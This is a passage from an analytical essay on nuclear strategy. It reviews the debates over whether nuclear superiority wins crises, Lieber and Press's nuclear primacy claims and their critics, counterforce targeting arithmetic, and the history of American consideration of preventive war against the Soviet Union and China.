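Kroenig used data from the International Crisis Behavior project, a long-running catalogue of international confrontations. He found 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. Some involved more than two such states, so the crises produced 26 pairs of opponents. He entered each pair twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as successful only if the crisis ended in its victory, so compromise and stalemate were failures along with defeat. After controlling for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes, he found that superior states were more likely to win. He later told a wider readership that the state with more warheads had been more than ten times as likely to prevail.

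In a 2013 draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran Kroenig's analysis. His data include two entries for each pair of countries, one for each side, but the second adds no information because if the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union has lost it. Kroenig grouped the entries to account for this, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error widened the margin of uncertainty around the effect by about 43 percent. If superiority had no effect, a result as strong as Kroenig's would appear by chance about 3 times in 1,000 by his original figures, about 4 times in 100 after the correction, and about 7 times in 100 with a method better suited to small samples. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is 5 in 100.

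The change from 4 to 7 in 100 weakens Kroenig's result from strong to suggestive but does not refute it. The result now depends more on how each crisis is classified, and Higgins and colleagues questioned seven of his decisions.

| Crisis | Kroenig's coding | Proposed change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Stalemate | Soviet victory | The Soviet Union kept American forces from holding the north |
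| Berlin Wall, 1961 | Includes France | Drop France | France had no usable weapons until 1964 |
| Congo, 1964 | US against USSR | Drop the crisis | The United States was barely involved |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Includes Israel | Drop Israel | The CIA thought Israel had no weapons yet |
| Ussuri River, 1969 | Soviet victory | Stalemate | Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | American victory | Stalemate | China achieved some of its aims |
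| India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2001 | India superior | Neither superior | Estimates of the two arsenals overlap |

Some of these changes are as debatable as the originals. Whether the Soviet Union won in Korea, for example, depends on what one thinks it wanted. Higgins and colleagues therefore generated many copies of the dataset, using each of their alternative codings with a chosen probability, to see how much doubt about the codings Kroenig's result could withstand. Even when each alternative had only a 5 percent chance of being used, the result was not statistically significant at the lenient 10 percent level. However, the corrected result was already near that threshold before they changed any codings.

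A more serious problem is that the states with more warheads nearly always had stronger conventional forces as well. The only exceptions were the American and Soviet confrontations over Angola and Afghanistan. No democracy in the data had stronger conventional forces and a smaller nuclear arsenal than its opponent. If the United States won a crisis, its navy and air force may have been the reason. Even with better coding, the statistics could not separate their effect from that of its warheads, because no comparable country had one without the other.

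In the same data, Higgins and colleagues found that winning was more consistently associated with having a second-strike capability than with superiority. Second-strike capability was significant at the usual level in all but two of the versions of the analysis they compared, while superiority was significant in none. They suggest that a state whose forces could not survive an attack has much more to fear from escalation, but that once both sides can retaliate, extra warheads add little to either side's resolve. This fits Glaser's view, but it rests on the same 26 pairs, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so little data. For some of their estimated effects, the plausible range ran from almost nothing to an increase of more than 80 percent in the chance of victory.

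Glaser also objected that many of the crises were too mild for anyone to have thought about nuclear war. He would exclude, for example, the 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. The serious American-Soviet crises that remain happened before both sides had secure second-strike forces, so they cannot show whether superiority helps once both sides have them. Kroenig replied, correctly, that leaving out mild crises would bias the sample, because an outmatched government may keep a crisis mild by backing down early. But a crisis can also stay mild because nobody cared much about it, and his data do not distinguish the two kinds. He concedes that there are too few cases from the height of the Cold War to settle his disagreement with Glaser.

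### When the weaker side stands firm

Superiority may even be a handicap. Two 2023 papers, Lauren Sukin's Carnegie Endowment paper on superiority and *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority* by Sukin and Abby Fanlo, examined crises in which one arsenal was much larger than the other. According to Preble and Ruiz's summary, they found that the larger arsenal either did not help or made success less likely, because the weaker state showed more resolve when its survival was at stake. The earlier example can produce the same result. If a government thinks that backing down would mean its own destruction, its loss from backing down rises from 10 to perhaps 90, and it will accept a 90 percent risk of war. However, weak states that care little about an issue may never enter a crisis with a far stronger state, in which case those that do will show more resolve than weak states generally have.

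In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed 31 people. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and was far weaker. The Soviet Union responded with nuclear threats, some of them broadcast into China in Mandarin, and a KGB officer asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Mao Zedong agreed to talks when Chinese leaders came to fear that such a strike was near. Soviet superiority probably helped persuade him to negotiate, but it did not prevent the ambush or force Chinese troops off the island.

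India also behaved cautiously during the fighting at Kargil in 1999, although Kroenig codes it as the superior side. Its government forbade its forces to cross the line dividing Kashmir and opened no other fronts. In 1965, when it had no nuclear weapons, India had answered a similar incursion by crossing the line and opening other fronts. The Indian army chief wrote that nobody at the leadership's meetings had discussed the nuclear factor. Kroenig answers that his theory never predicted recklessness. He says he would expect India to restrain itself and still fight hard enough to drive the intruders out, as it did. But it is hard for any single case to contradict a theory that fits both restraint and escalation.

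Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue that nuclear crises differ in whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and in whether leaders can control escalation. When neither side would gain and leaders have firm control, nuclear weapons hardly matter and conventional strength decides the outcome, as in the standoff between India and China at Doklam in 2017. When neither side would gain but control is weak, the crisis becomes a contest of resolve. Superiority matters most when a side would gain by striking first and control is weak, as might be the case in a war between the United States and North Korea. The average effect of superiority across crises therefore depends on which kinds are in the sample.

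### Cuba

The United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the missiles be removed, and Khrushchev agreed on the thirteenth day of the crisis. Advocates of superiority think the American lead of nearly eight to one in warheads explains the outcome.

General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to McNamara during the crisis that the United States had the strategic advantage and that "this is no time to run scared". Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon later said that American nuclear preponderance was "what made the Russians back off". Kroenig gives most weight to private messages such as Taylor's, because they were not written to impress the public. He also thinks the Soviet decision to send the missiles shows that the balance mattered to Moscow, which wanted to threaten American territory more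 effectively.

Preble and Ruiz rely on Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings. On 16 October, when his advisers were discussing whether an air strike could destroy the missiles before anyone launched them, he asked, "What difference does it make?" and said the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". After the crisis he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me".

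Kennedy also made a concession. The United States had missiles in Turkey that could reach the Soviet Union, and on 27 October he told his advisers that most people would consider it fair to trade them for the ones in Cuba. McGeorge Bundy warned that allies would lose faith in American protection if Washington seemed to be selling out Turkey. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to offer the trade in secret, along with a public promise not to invade Cuba, and the public did not learn about the trade for decades. Preble and Ruiz say that Dillon did not know about it either, which weakens his testimony about why Khrushchev backed down. If the crisis ended in a compromise, Kroenig's statistical method should count it as a failure for the side with more warheads.

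Negeen Pegahi, another reviewer published by Goldgeier and colleagues, examined the four quotations Kroenig uses for this case. An American cites the American advantage in only one of them. Two are American guesses about Soviet thinking, and the fourth compares American casualties in a war in 1962 with casualties in a later one. Kroenig replied that high officials would not have raised the balance so often if it were irrelevant. That is reasonable, but it shows only that they thought about the balance, not that they would have acted differently without it.

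The recordings are better evidence about Kennedy than anything available from the Soviet side, and they show that superiority did not reassure him. They provide much less evidence about Khrushchev. He may have been more frightened than Kennedy because he had more to lose, which is all that Kroenig's theory requires. He may also have retreated because the American navy dominated the Caribbean, or because he had obtained an American promise not to invade Cuba, which he described in a private note as the goal of the whole operation. Preble and Ruiz grant that American superiority may have coerced him, but they think it equally plausible that a badly planned Soviet operation would have collapsed anyway.

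Preble and Ruiz also describe what happened on B-59, a Soviet submarine that American ships tried to force to the surface with depth charges on 27 October. Its captain, thinking that war had begun, ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused his consent. Preble and Ruiz think this counts against Kroenig's theory, because no head of state controlled what happened on the submarine. But brinkmanship, like Schelling's argument about limited wars, depends on dangers that leaders do not control. The incident instead undermines the theory's assumption that a government can judge how much risk it is taking. Taylor was confident of the American advantage, but the Soviet Union had about 158 warheads in Cuba, far more than Washington supposed. Around 80 of them were for cruise missiles that could have hit an invading force.

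### What the evidence can bear

The crises do not justify the claim that superiority makes victory ten times as likely. They also do not show that superiority has no effect, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected among 26 pairs of opponents. Preble and Ruiz argue that nobody should expect statistics to settle the matter, since each crisis had its own leaders and accidents. Their point about leaders and accidents also applies to Cuba, the case they rely on most.

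Glaser and Kroenig agree that, against an opponent with only a few warheads, a state that can cut a possible attack from ten warheads to one can accept more risk, and that the opponent will probably notice. Neither the statistics nor the documents give a similar reason to expect leverage from adding a thousand warheads when both sides can already destroy each other's major cities. The case for seeking superiority over Russia as bargaining leverage therefore depends on Kroenig's reasoning, particularly his belief that leaders facing the loss of most of their country would still act on the difference between a terrible war and a slightly worse one.

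## Counterforce and nuclear primacy

Kroenig and Glaser debate cases in which a rival can still retaliate. A state with nuclear primacy could strike first and leave its rival unable to retaliate. A state with only superiority might destroy nine tenths of its rival's missiles and then lose ten cities to the rest. Primacy cannot be judged from the ratio of warheads, because it depends on whether a state can find and destroy all of its rival's long-range weapons before any are launched.

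### Why the last few missiles matter most

Suppose a country keeps 200 missiles in separate silos and its enemy knows where they are. Each attacking warhead has a 90 percent chance of reaching its target and exploding, and if it does, a 90 percent chance of destroying the silo. Each warhead therefore has an 81 percent chance of success, so one warhead per silo leaves 38 silos intact on average. If warheads succeed or fail independently, a silo has a 3.6 percent chance (0.19 × 0.19) of surviving two, which leaves about seven silos on average. With *n* warheads per silo, the average number left is 200 × 0.19ⁿ, and the chance that none is left is (1 − 0.19ⁿ)²⁰⁰.

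| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 38 | Practically nil |
| 2 | 400 | 7.2 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.26 | 77% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

The first 400 warheads destroy about 193 missiles, and the next 600 destroy only seven more. A government that wants damage limitation could reasonably stop at 400, but one that wants primacy needs the other 600, because seven surviving missiles with three warheads each could hit 21 cities.

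The calculation assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, which is not true of real shots. If all three warheads aimed at a silo ride on one missile, a single launch failure leaves the silo intact, and about 20 silos survive instead of one or two. Planners can avoid this by drawing the three warheads from different missiles, but that does not help with an error that affects the whole force, such as silos that turn out to be stronger than intelligence suggested. If the true chance of success were 50 percent instead of 81, five warheads per silo would leave about six silos. The size of such errors is unknown because nobody has ever fired hundreds of missiles at real silos.

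Accuracy affects the odds of destroying a silo more than explosive power does. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If a warhead can destroy a silo from a distance *R* and has a circular error probable of *C*, the probability that it fails to destroy the silo is 0.5 raised to the power (*R*/*C*)². *R* grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, so halving the error helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Overestimating accuracy therefore leaves more silos intact than planned. If the missiles in the example had an error 20 percent larger than expected, three warheads per silo would leave four or five silos intact, and if the error were 50 percent larger, they would leave about 15.

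### An attack on Russia, on paper

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) ran a calculation of this kind on the real Russian arsenal. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the usual name for mutual vulnerability. They concluded that the United States was almost able to disarm both Russia and China.

Their first reason was that Russia's mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons, its submarines were usually in port, and its satellites and radars would give its leaders at most a few minutes of warning. Their second was that the United States had put accurate missiles on its submarines, replaced several hundred warheads with much more powerful ones, and improved the guidance of its land-based missiles.

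In the scenario, the United States launched a surprise attack in peacetime after secretly readying most of its bombers and submarines, and Russia did nothing to protect its forces. Russia had 291 mobile missiles based at 40 garrisons. In one version all of them were in their garrisons, and in another about nine were in the field but American satellites had found them. Russia could not launch anything before the first warheads landed. James Wirtz, a critic whose letter appears in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), counted 2,890 American weapons aimed at 799 targets, or between three and four for each.

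In Lieber and Press's main calculation, no Russian long-range weapon survived the American attack. In a shorter version of the study for *Foreign Affairs*, they reported that the attack would still work if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 percent of them functioned, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

Lieber and Press chose Russia because it was the hardest case. China had 80 to 130 nuclear weapons, and Sauer thought that only about 30 could reach another continent. Its fixed missiles needed fuelling before launch. The newer, mobile DF-31 could reach the continental United States only from a small area north of Korea, which made it easier to search for. Lieber and Press therefore thought that China, unlike Russia, could do little to protect its long-range force even with warning of a crisis.

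Lieber and Press did not expect Washington to attack, but they expected Russia and China to build more weapons and keep them at higher alert. They worried that if the two countries had not done so before a crisis, China might send its missiles out of their garrisons to save them, and American officials might mistake this for preparation to attack. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance*, Lieber and Press thought hawks would welcome primacy because they trusted American power, while doves would fear that it would make Washington aggressive. "Owls", who worry mostly about accidents, would fear that threatened governments might hand control of their weapons to lower-level commanders.

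### Could Russia really be caught asleep?

The surprise-attack scenario drew most of the criticism. Within weeks, Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, pointed out on his blog that Soviet and Russian planners had always expected a period of tension before any attack, in which they could disperse their missiles (*Speaking of nuclear primacy*, 2006). Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, added that the United States could not prepare for an attack unnoticed. Its bombers sat unarmed in peacetime, and it would take at least 12 hours to arm the first and about 72 to arm most of the force. Crews would have to assemble and refuelling aircraft would have to move while Russian intelligence was watching more closely than usual.

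Wirtz pointed out that American leaders have no reason to attack Russia while it is relaxed enough to be vulnerable, and that Russia will no longer be relaxed once a crisis gives them a reason. Lieber and Press conceded that a surprise attack in peacetime was very unlikely, but answered that great powers do not normally leave their forces open to one, least of all Russia, which Germany surprised in June 1941. They also thought that dispersal might stop working, because Russian submarine crews who rarely went to sea were losing their skill at evading pursuit.

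Blair and Chen accepted that dispersal would be dangerous while under way, but thought it would calm a crisis once complete, since Russia would again be able to retaliate. This seems right, and it narrows the danger that Lieber and Press described to a period of hours or days. Some danger remains because a president might have to decide during that period.

Warning time matters less than the early argument implied. Land-based missiles take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, long enough for a government to launch its own. Submarine missiles fired from nearby take about 15 minutes or less, but before 1992 they were not accurate enough to destroy silos. Blair and Chen agreed that the accurate Trident missile deployed in 1992 had made launching on warning impractical for Russia, but added that the difference in time was between a few seconds and a few minutes, too little for an American planner to rely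 on. Podvig thought the gap in Russia's eastern radar coverage was smaller than it looked. Lieber and Press replied that stealth bombers and cruise missiles could hit the targets that submarines in the Pacific could not reach undetected.

Their assumption about mobile missiles was weaker. Experts had told them that at times Russia had no mobile missiles in the field. But people with access to intelligence told Blair and Chen that Russia usually had one or two regiments of nine missiles each in the field, and occasionally three. Blair and Chen raised the estimate of surviving Russian weapons from zero to somewhere between a handful and tens. If satellites missed one regiment, Russia would have more missiles left than in the earlier example of an attack with three warheads per silo.

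The critics also doubted the accuracy figures. Published estimates differ by 30 percent or more, and the critics thought Lieber and Press had chosen optimistic ones. If missiles also performed worse in war than in tests, the total error might be 40 to 50 percent larger than the model allowed. Lieber and Press had tested an error of 20 percent.

### Command, fallout and the point of attacking

Lieber and Press left Russian command centres off their list of targets. Blair and Chen thought this omitted the only attack that could plausibly disarm Russia. If the general staff could not send the order to launch, it would not matter how many missiles survived. The Soviet Union had tried to address this weakness with Perimetr, a system operational since 1985 that used rockets to broadcast launch orders to missile bases. Podvig thought the fully automatic version, known as Dead Hand, had never entered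 service.

Blair and Chen thought that Lieber and Press exaggerated what American missiles could do to Russian ones, but also that both superpowers had long doubted their ability to retaliate after a massive attack and had prepared to fire early instead. If so, the vulnerability that Lieber and Press described in 2006 was not new. Russian submarine and mobile missile patrols had collapsed with the Soviet Union in 1991, and the next 15 years brought no new arms race or nuclear crisis between Russia and the United States. Blair and Chen took this as evidence that primacy has little political effect. But relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good for most of that time, and Lieber and Press were mainly warning about what happens when relations are bad.

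Fallout was another problem, because a warhead that explodes at ground level to crush a silo throws up radioactive dirt, which kills people far downwind. Wirtz cited an estimate that a "limited" American attack on Soviet nuclear forces, with 4,108 warheads, would have killed or injured between 25 and 54 million people. He expected the smaller attack in the scenario to cause casualties near the low end of that range. Russia could also have killed millions in allied countries by using its short-range weapons against American bases in Europe and Japan.

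Wirtz thought that the United States might even lose its lead by launching a nuclear attack on Russia, because it would have used most of its arsenal while other nuclear states kept theirs. Lieber and Press answered that the United States would still have more than 350 deployed strategic warheads immediately afterward and over 1,000 within days, more than any other country.

### How much retaliation deters?

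The most important disagreement was about how a president would think. Sauer held that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter an attack, because he could not imagine American interests that would justify losing a major city. Wirtz argued that even a remote possibility of retaliation would stop all but the most reckless leader. On this view the calculation is irrelevant. Lieber and Press answered that governments had taken larger gambles in both world wars. Germany had lost more than 2 million people after invading France in 1914, and Japan had attacked a country with several times its output. In the 1950s American strategy called for an enormous nuclear attack on the whole communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, although nobody could rule out Soviet retaliation.

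Two episodes from Kennedy's presidency provide better evidence, because officials then had to estimate the retaliation they would actually face. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen studied a small surprise attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared. Kaysen thought the attack had a fair chance of substantial success. He expected it to kill fewer than a million Soviet people, probably about half a million, while the all-out war plan would have killed far more. But he could not promise that the surviving Soviet weapons would do little harm to the United States, and his estimates of American deaths ranged widely.

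Kennedy took the possibility of a first strike seriously enough to ask the Joint Chiefs whether the United States could still disarm the Soviet Union without suffering retaliation, but he never ordered one. This gives Wirtz some support, since Kennedy's odds of success were probably better than any later president's against Moscow. The support is limited because the Berlin Wall eased the crisis before he had to choose between a first strike and losing West Berlin.

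In September 1963 a committee of the National Security Council briefed President Kennedy on how a general nuclear war would go in the mid-1960s. Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. General Leon Johnson, who led the study, said they would. Kennedy asked whether this meant a nuclear stalemate, and Johnson said yes. Lieber and Press date the end of the first period of American primacy to this meeting.

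Lieber and Press also observe that Washington gave up its plan for massive early attack only when officials expected the surviving Soviet force to destroy several American cities, not when one or two Soviet bombs might have got through. If they are right, the threshold for deterrence lay above Sauer's single weapon, though still far below the hundreds that McNamara later specified. However, a war plan is weaker evidence than conduct in a war, and Eisenhower approved massive retaliation partly because he hoped he would never have to carry it out.

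### Finding weapons that move

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Brendan Green and Austin Long disputed the assumption, held by most strategists after 1963, that missile submarines had put primacy permanently out of reach. Using declassified documents and interviews, they found that the United States had spent heavily during the Cold War on locating Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and had more success than scholars had realised. The US Navy listened for submarines with seabed microphones and sent its own submarines to follow them. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine for about six weeks.

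Their findings cast doubt on the idea that being at sea is enough to keep a submarine safe. The Soviet Union later kept many of its missile submarines in waters near its own coast, where its navy could protect them. But sinking all of the submarines within minutes of each other would have been much harder than following them in peacetime. The Soviet Union also had 1,398 land-based missiles in 1990, by Podvig's count, so even perfect tracking at sea would not have given the United States primacy.

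In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) argued that hiding and hardening, which had protected Cold War arsenals, were both becoming less effective. Arsenals had also shrunk, which left fewer targets. By then Lieber and Press described the American aim as "strategic primacy", an ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces by every available means, including nuclear and conventional weapons, missile defence, cyberattacks and submarine hunting.

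*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017. If three such warheads were fired at each of 200 silos, and each shot succeeded or failed independently, about 151 silos would have survived in 1985 and between one and two in 2017. The paper also argued that satellites, drones and seabed sensors, along with faster processing of their data, were making it harder to hide mobile missiles and submarines.

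The claim about silos is better supported than the claim about concealment. It follows from published accuracy figures and simple arithmetic, and even a pessimistic reading of those figures implies a large change. The claim about concealment is partly a forecast, because the owner of a mobile missile can respond to a new sensor with decoys, jamming, tunnels or different habits. Blair and Chen had already argued in 2006 that cheap countermeasures would preserve the hiding side's advantage. Lieber and Press themselves accepted that many countries could make their forces much more survivable if they had the time and the motive.

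They also used accuracy to answer the objection about fallout. A warhead that lands very close to a silo can destroy it with much less explosive power, and can explode high enough that its fireball does not touch the ground, so it creates almost no fallout. Wirtz's objection still applies to the attack on Russia they modeled in 2006, because it depended on powerful warheads. Their answer works better for an attack on a few dozen weapons in a country such as North Korea, where low-yield warheads might be enough.

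### Should a state try to limit the damage?

Analysts disagree about why American officials kept buying counterforce weapons even when primacy seemed unattainable. In 2006 the Pentagon responded to Lieber and Press by insisting that American forces existed to retaliate. Sauer attributed the improvements to weapons laboratories and military staffs that had survived the Cold War by resisting reform. Blair and Chen thought American policy was aggressive but stopped short of primacy. Planners wanted to destroy 70 to 90 percent of each kind of Soviet target, and as late as 1991 the war plan assigned 69 warheads to a single radar north of Moscow. Lieber and Press remarked that arms control specialists denied that the United States sought to neutralize enemy arsenals, while planners of regional wars thought it obvious. The Chinese government probably cares less about the motive than about the missiles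 themselves.

Lieber and Press came to support counterforce, though Press had earlier said that he favoured a restrained foreign policy, under which the dangers of primacy probably outweighed the benefits. By 2016 they were worried that if the United States was winning a conventional war against a nuclear-armed state, enemy leaders who expected prison or death if they lost might use a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire. NATO had planned to do the same when it thought Soviet conventional forces were too strong to stop. With accurate weapons, the United States could persuade the enemy leaders to accept exile, or destroy most of their arsenal if they refused. A nuclear weapon can destroy a target whose position the attacker knows only roughly, because even the least powerful one in the American arsenal explodes with the force of about 300 tons of TNT, compared with 3 to 5 tons for the largest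 conventional bomb.

Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) that Washington should stop trying to preserve an ability to limit damage in an all-out war with China, because China had the means to make its forces survivable and the United States could not expect to prevent much of the damage. They also argued that the effort would add little to deterrence of Chinese attacks on American allies, harm relations, and put pressure on both sides to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

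Part of this disagreement, like the one over bargaining leverage, is resolved by specifying the size of the enemy's arsenal. An attack that destroys nine tenths of 600 warheads still leaves 60. Lieber and Press's argument is persuasive for an arsenal like North Korea's, and Glaser and Fetter's is persuasive for a large and growing one. China's arsenal in 2006 was somewhere between these cases, and which argument applied depended largely on whether it would stay small.

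### The forecast after twenty years

Lieber and Press expected the balance to keep shifting toward the United States, although they also expected Russia and China to resist. In a comment under Podvig's post, Press guessed that Russia's response would be restrained and China's much more vigorous, because China could plausibly find itself at war with the United States over Taiwan. A vigorous Chinese response would make their forecast about the balance less likely to hold.

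At the time it was unclear whether anyone would react. President Putin vowed to spend more on defence, and the former prime minister Yegor Gaidar predicted that alarm over American primacy would lead Russia to spend more on its nuclear forces. But Safranchuk (2006) reported that even conservative Russians such as the retired general Leonid Ivashov dismissed the idea that the United States had achieved primacy. Sauer expected China to keep accepting the imbalance, as it had since the 1960s. Blair and Chen explained that China had been content with this because its leaders thought a small force that could retaliate after an attack was enough to prevent blackmail, and they placed no value on parity.

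Russia did build new mobile missiles and a new class of missile submarines, and new radars now cover the old gap in the east. Podvig had accepted that Russia might have as few as 150 land-based missiles by about 2010, but it has kept roughly 300. The United States also has fewer weapons to attack with, about 1,770 deployed warheads today compared with the 2,890 used in the attack that Lieber and Press modelled.

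China's change was larger. Its stockpile has more than doubled since 2013, and in 2021 researchers using satellite photographs found about 300 new silos under construction in the north of the country. Some may be empty, but an attacker who cannot tell which would have to hit them all. Aiming three warheads at each silo would take about 900, roughly half of what the United States has deployed, without covering China's mobile missiles or submarines. The Pentagon also reports that China is preparing to launch some missiles on warning of an attack, the higher alert that Lieber and Press predicted.

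Their claim that the United States could disarm China was therefore plausible in 2006 but is much less so in 2026. Their warning that China would respond has held up better, and Sauer was wrong to expect that it would not. It is harder to say how much American counterforce contributed to that response, because China was also growing richer, preparing for a possible war over Taiwan and watching the United States build missile defences. Its leaders have not explained why they gave up a small arsenal that had satisfied them for forty years.

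## Temporary superiority and the case for preventive war

Lieber and Press thought in 2006 that the United States could nearly disarm China, and within fifteen years China was building hundreds of new silos. A government that sees such a change coming may want to use its advantage before losing it. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from growing stronger, and preemptively when it thinks the rival is about to attack. American officials considered preventive attacks on the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1954 and on China's nuclear programme between 1960 and 1964, but carried out neither.

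### The promise a rising state cannot make

War is costly, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained that they may fail when the balance of power is shifting, because nobody can force a state to keep an agreement once it has become stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

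Suppose that two states are dividing the income from a disputed region, worth 100 a year. One of them, the declining state, has a 70 percent chance of winning the whole region if they fight this year, but only a 40 percent chance from next year on. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of the region's value. Fighting now is worth 63 a year to the declining state (70 percent of 90) and 27 to its rival, so both would do better this year by splitting the 100 into 65 and 35. But next year the rival could expect 54 from a war (60 percent of 90) and would no longer settle for 35. The declining state would then keep at most 46 a year, and perhaps only the 36 it could expect from fighting at that point, so it does better by fighting now.

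The rival could try to prevent war by giving up the whole 100 this year. That would leave the declining state 37 better off than war, but this advantage would then shrink by at least 17 every year, and after three more years the state would be worse off than if it had fought.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for war. If governments care enough about the future, war follows when the shift in power, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. With a shift of 30 percentage points, war follows if it would destroy less than about 23 percent of the value. If war destroyed 30 percent, fighting now would be worth 49 a year to the declining state, while a settlement next year could leave it as much as 58. Peace would then be possible but not certain, because the rival might still demand too much.

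Between nuclear states, the share destroyed depends mainly on retaliation. A state may lose little by attacking a rival that has no bomb, or none that can reach it. Once the rival has a secure second-strike capability, the loss would be far above 23 percent, and a preventive war would make no sense however fast the balance of power was shifting. The temptation to attack should therefore be greatest before the rival has survivable forces.

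In Fearon's argument, neither government misjudges the other's strength or motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Germany could have put little trust in a promise not to once the Russian army had grown. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

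He also describes two ways to avoid preventive war. The rising state could give away or limit the sources of its new strength, or the declining state could bind itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands. Both are hard to arrange between governments that cannot enforce each other's promises.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem. If the loser survives and recovers, it may start to rise again, and the winner will face the same choice a few years later.

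### Four years of monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little control over Soviet conduct. Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin a few months later. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

One reason was the small number of bombs. Norris and Kristensen estimate that the United States had 11 warheads in 1946 and 110 in 1948. Few aircraft could carry them, and the Truman administration kept most of the weapons out of military hands. Military planners also doubted that the bombs would be enough. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army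 could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe, so America's allies would have suffered in a war that Washington began.

Truman also disliked the bomb. In July 1948 he told advisers that it was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. His allies were uneasy about it too. When he said in November 1950 that the United States was considering using the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to see him.

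Finally, nobody in Washington knew how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### A wasting asset

The historian Marc Trachtenberg called his study of the next five years *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) because American leaders knew their advantage would not last. He found that senior officers and officials took preventive war more seriously than later accounts suggested. Between February and April 1950, a team led by Paul Nitze wrote *NSC-68*, a review of American strategy. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do serious damage to the United States in a surprise attack.

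Some officials thought the United States should act before then. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered. Truman rejected preventive war in a national broadcast on 1 September.

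The military balance seemed to favour the United States, which had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American territory only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships. Nitze's team still advised against a preventive war. It expected the Soviet government to survive an atomic attack and use its army to dominate most of Europe and Asia, and it expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant. Trachtenberg thought that American leaders felt too weak in 1950 and 1951 to risk a confrontation and wanted to rearm first. By the time rearmament had made them more confident, the Soviet Union had more bombs to retaliate with.

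In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely became unbearable, the government would have to consider whether "our duty to future generations" required starting a war at the best moment. Powell identifies this as a separate cause of war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring a rival forever with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. This can lead to war even if the balance of power never shifts.

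Eisenhower decided against preventive war. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. By the end of that year his administration had ruled out preventive war in its formal security policy. His question resembles Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection, since even a successful attack would have left the United States with a defeated Soviet Union to occupy or watch.

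### "Strangle the baby in the cradle"

China was weaker than the Soviet Union, and American officials came closer to attacking it. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to show that the Kennedy administration went beyond discussing an attack. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China intolerable. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, recalled him wondering whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

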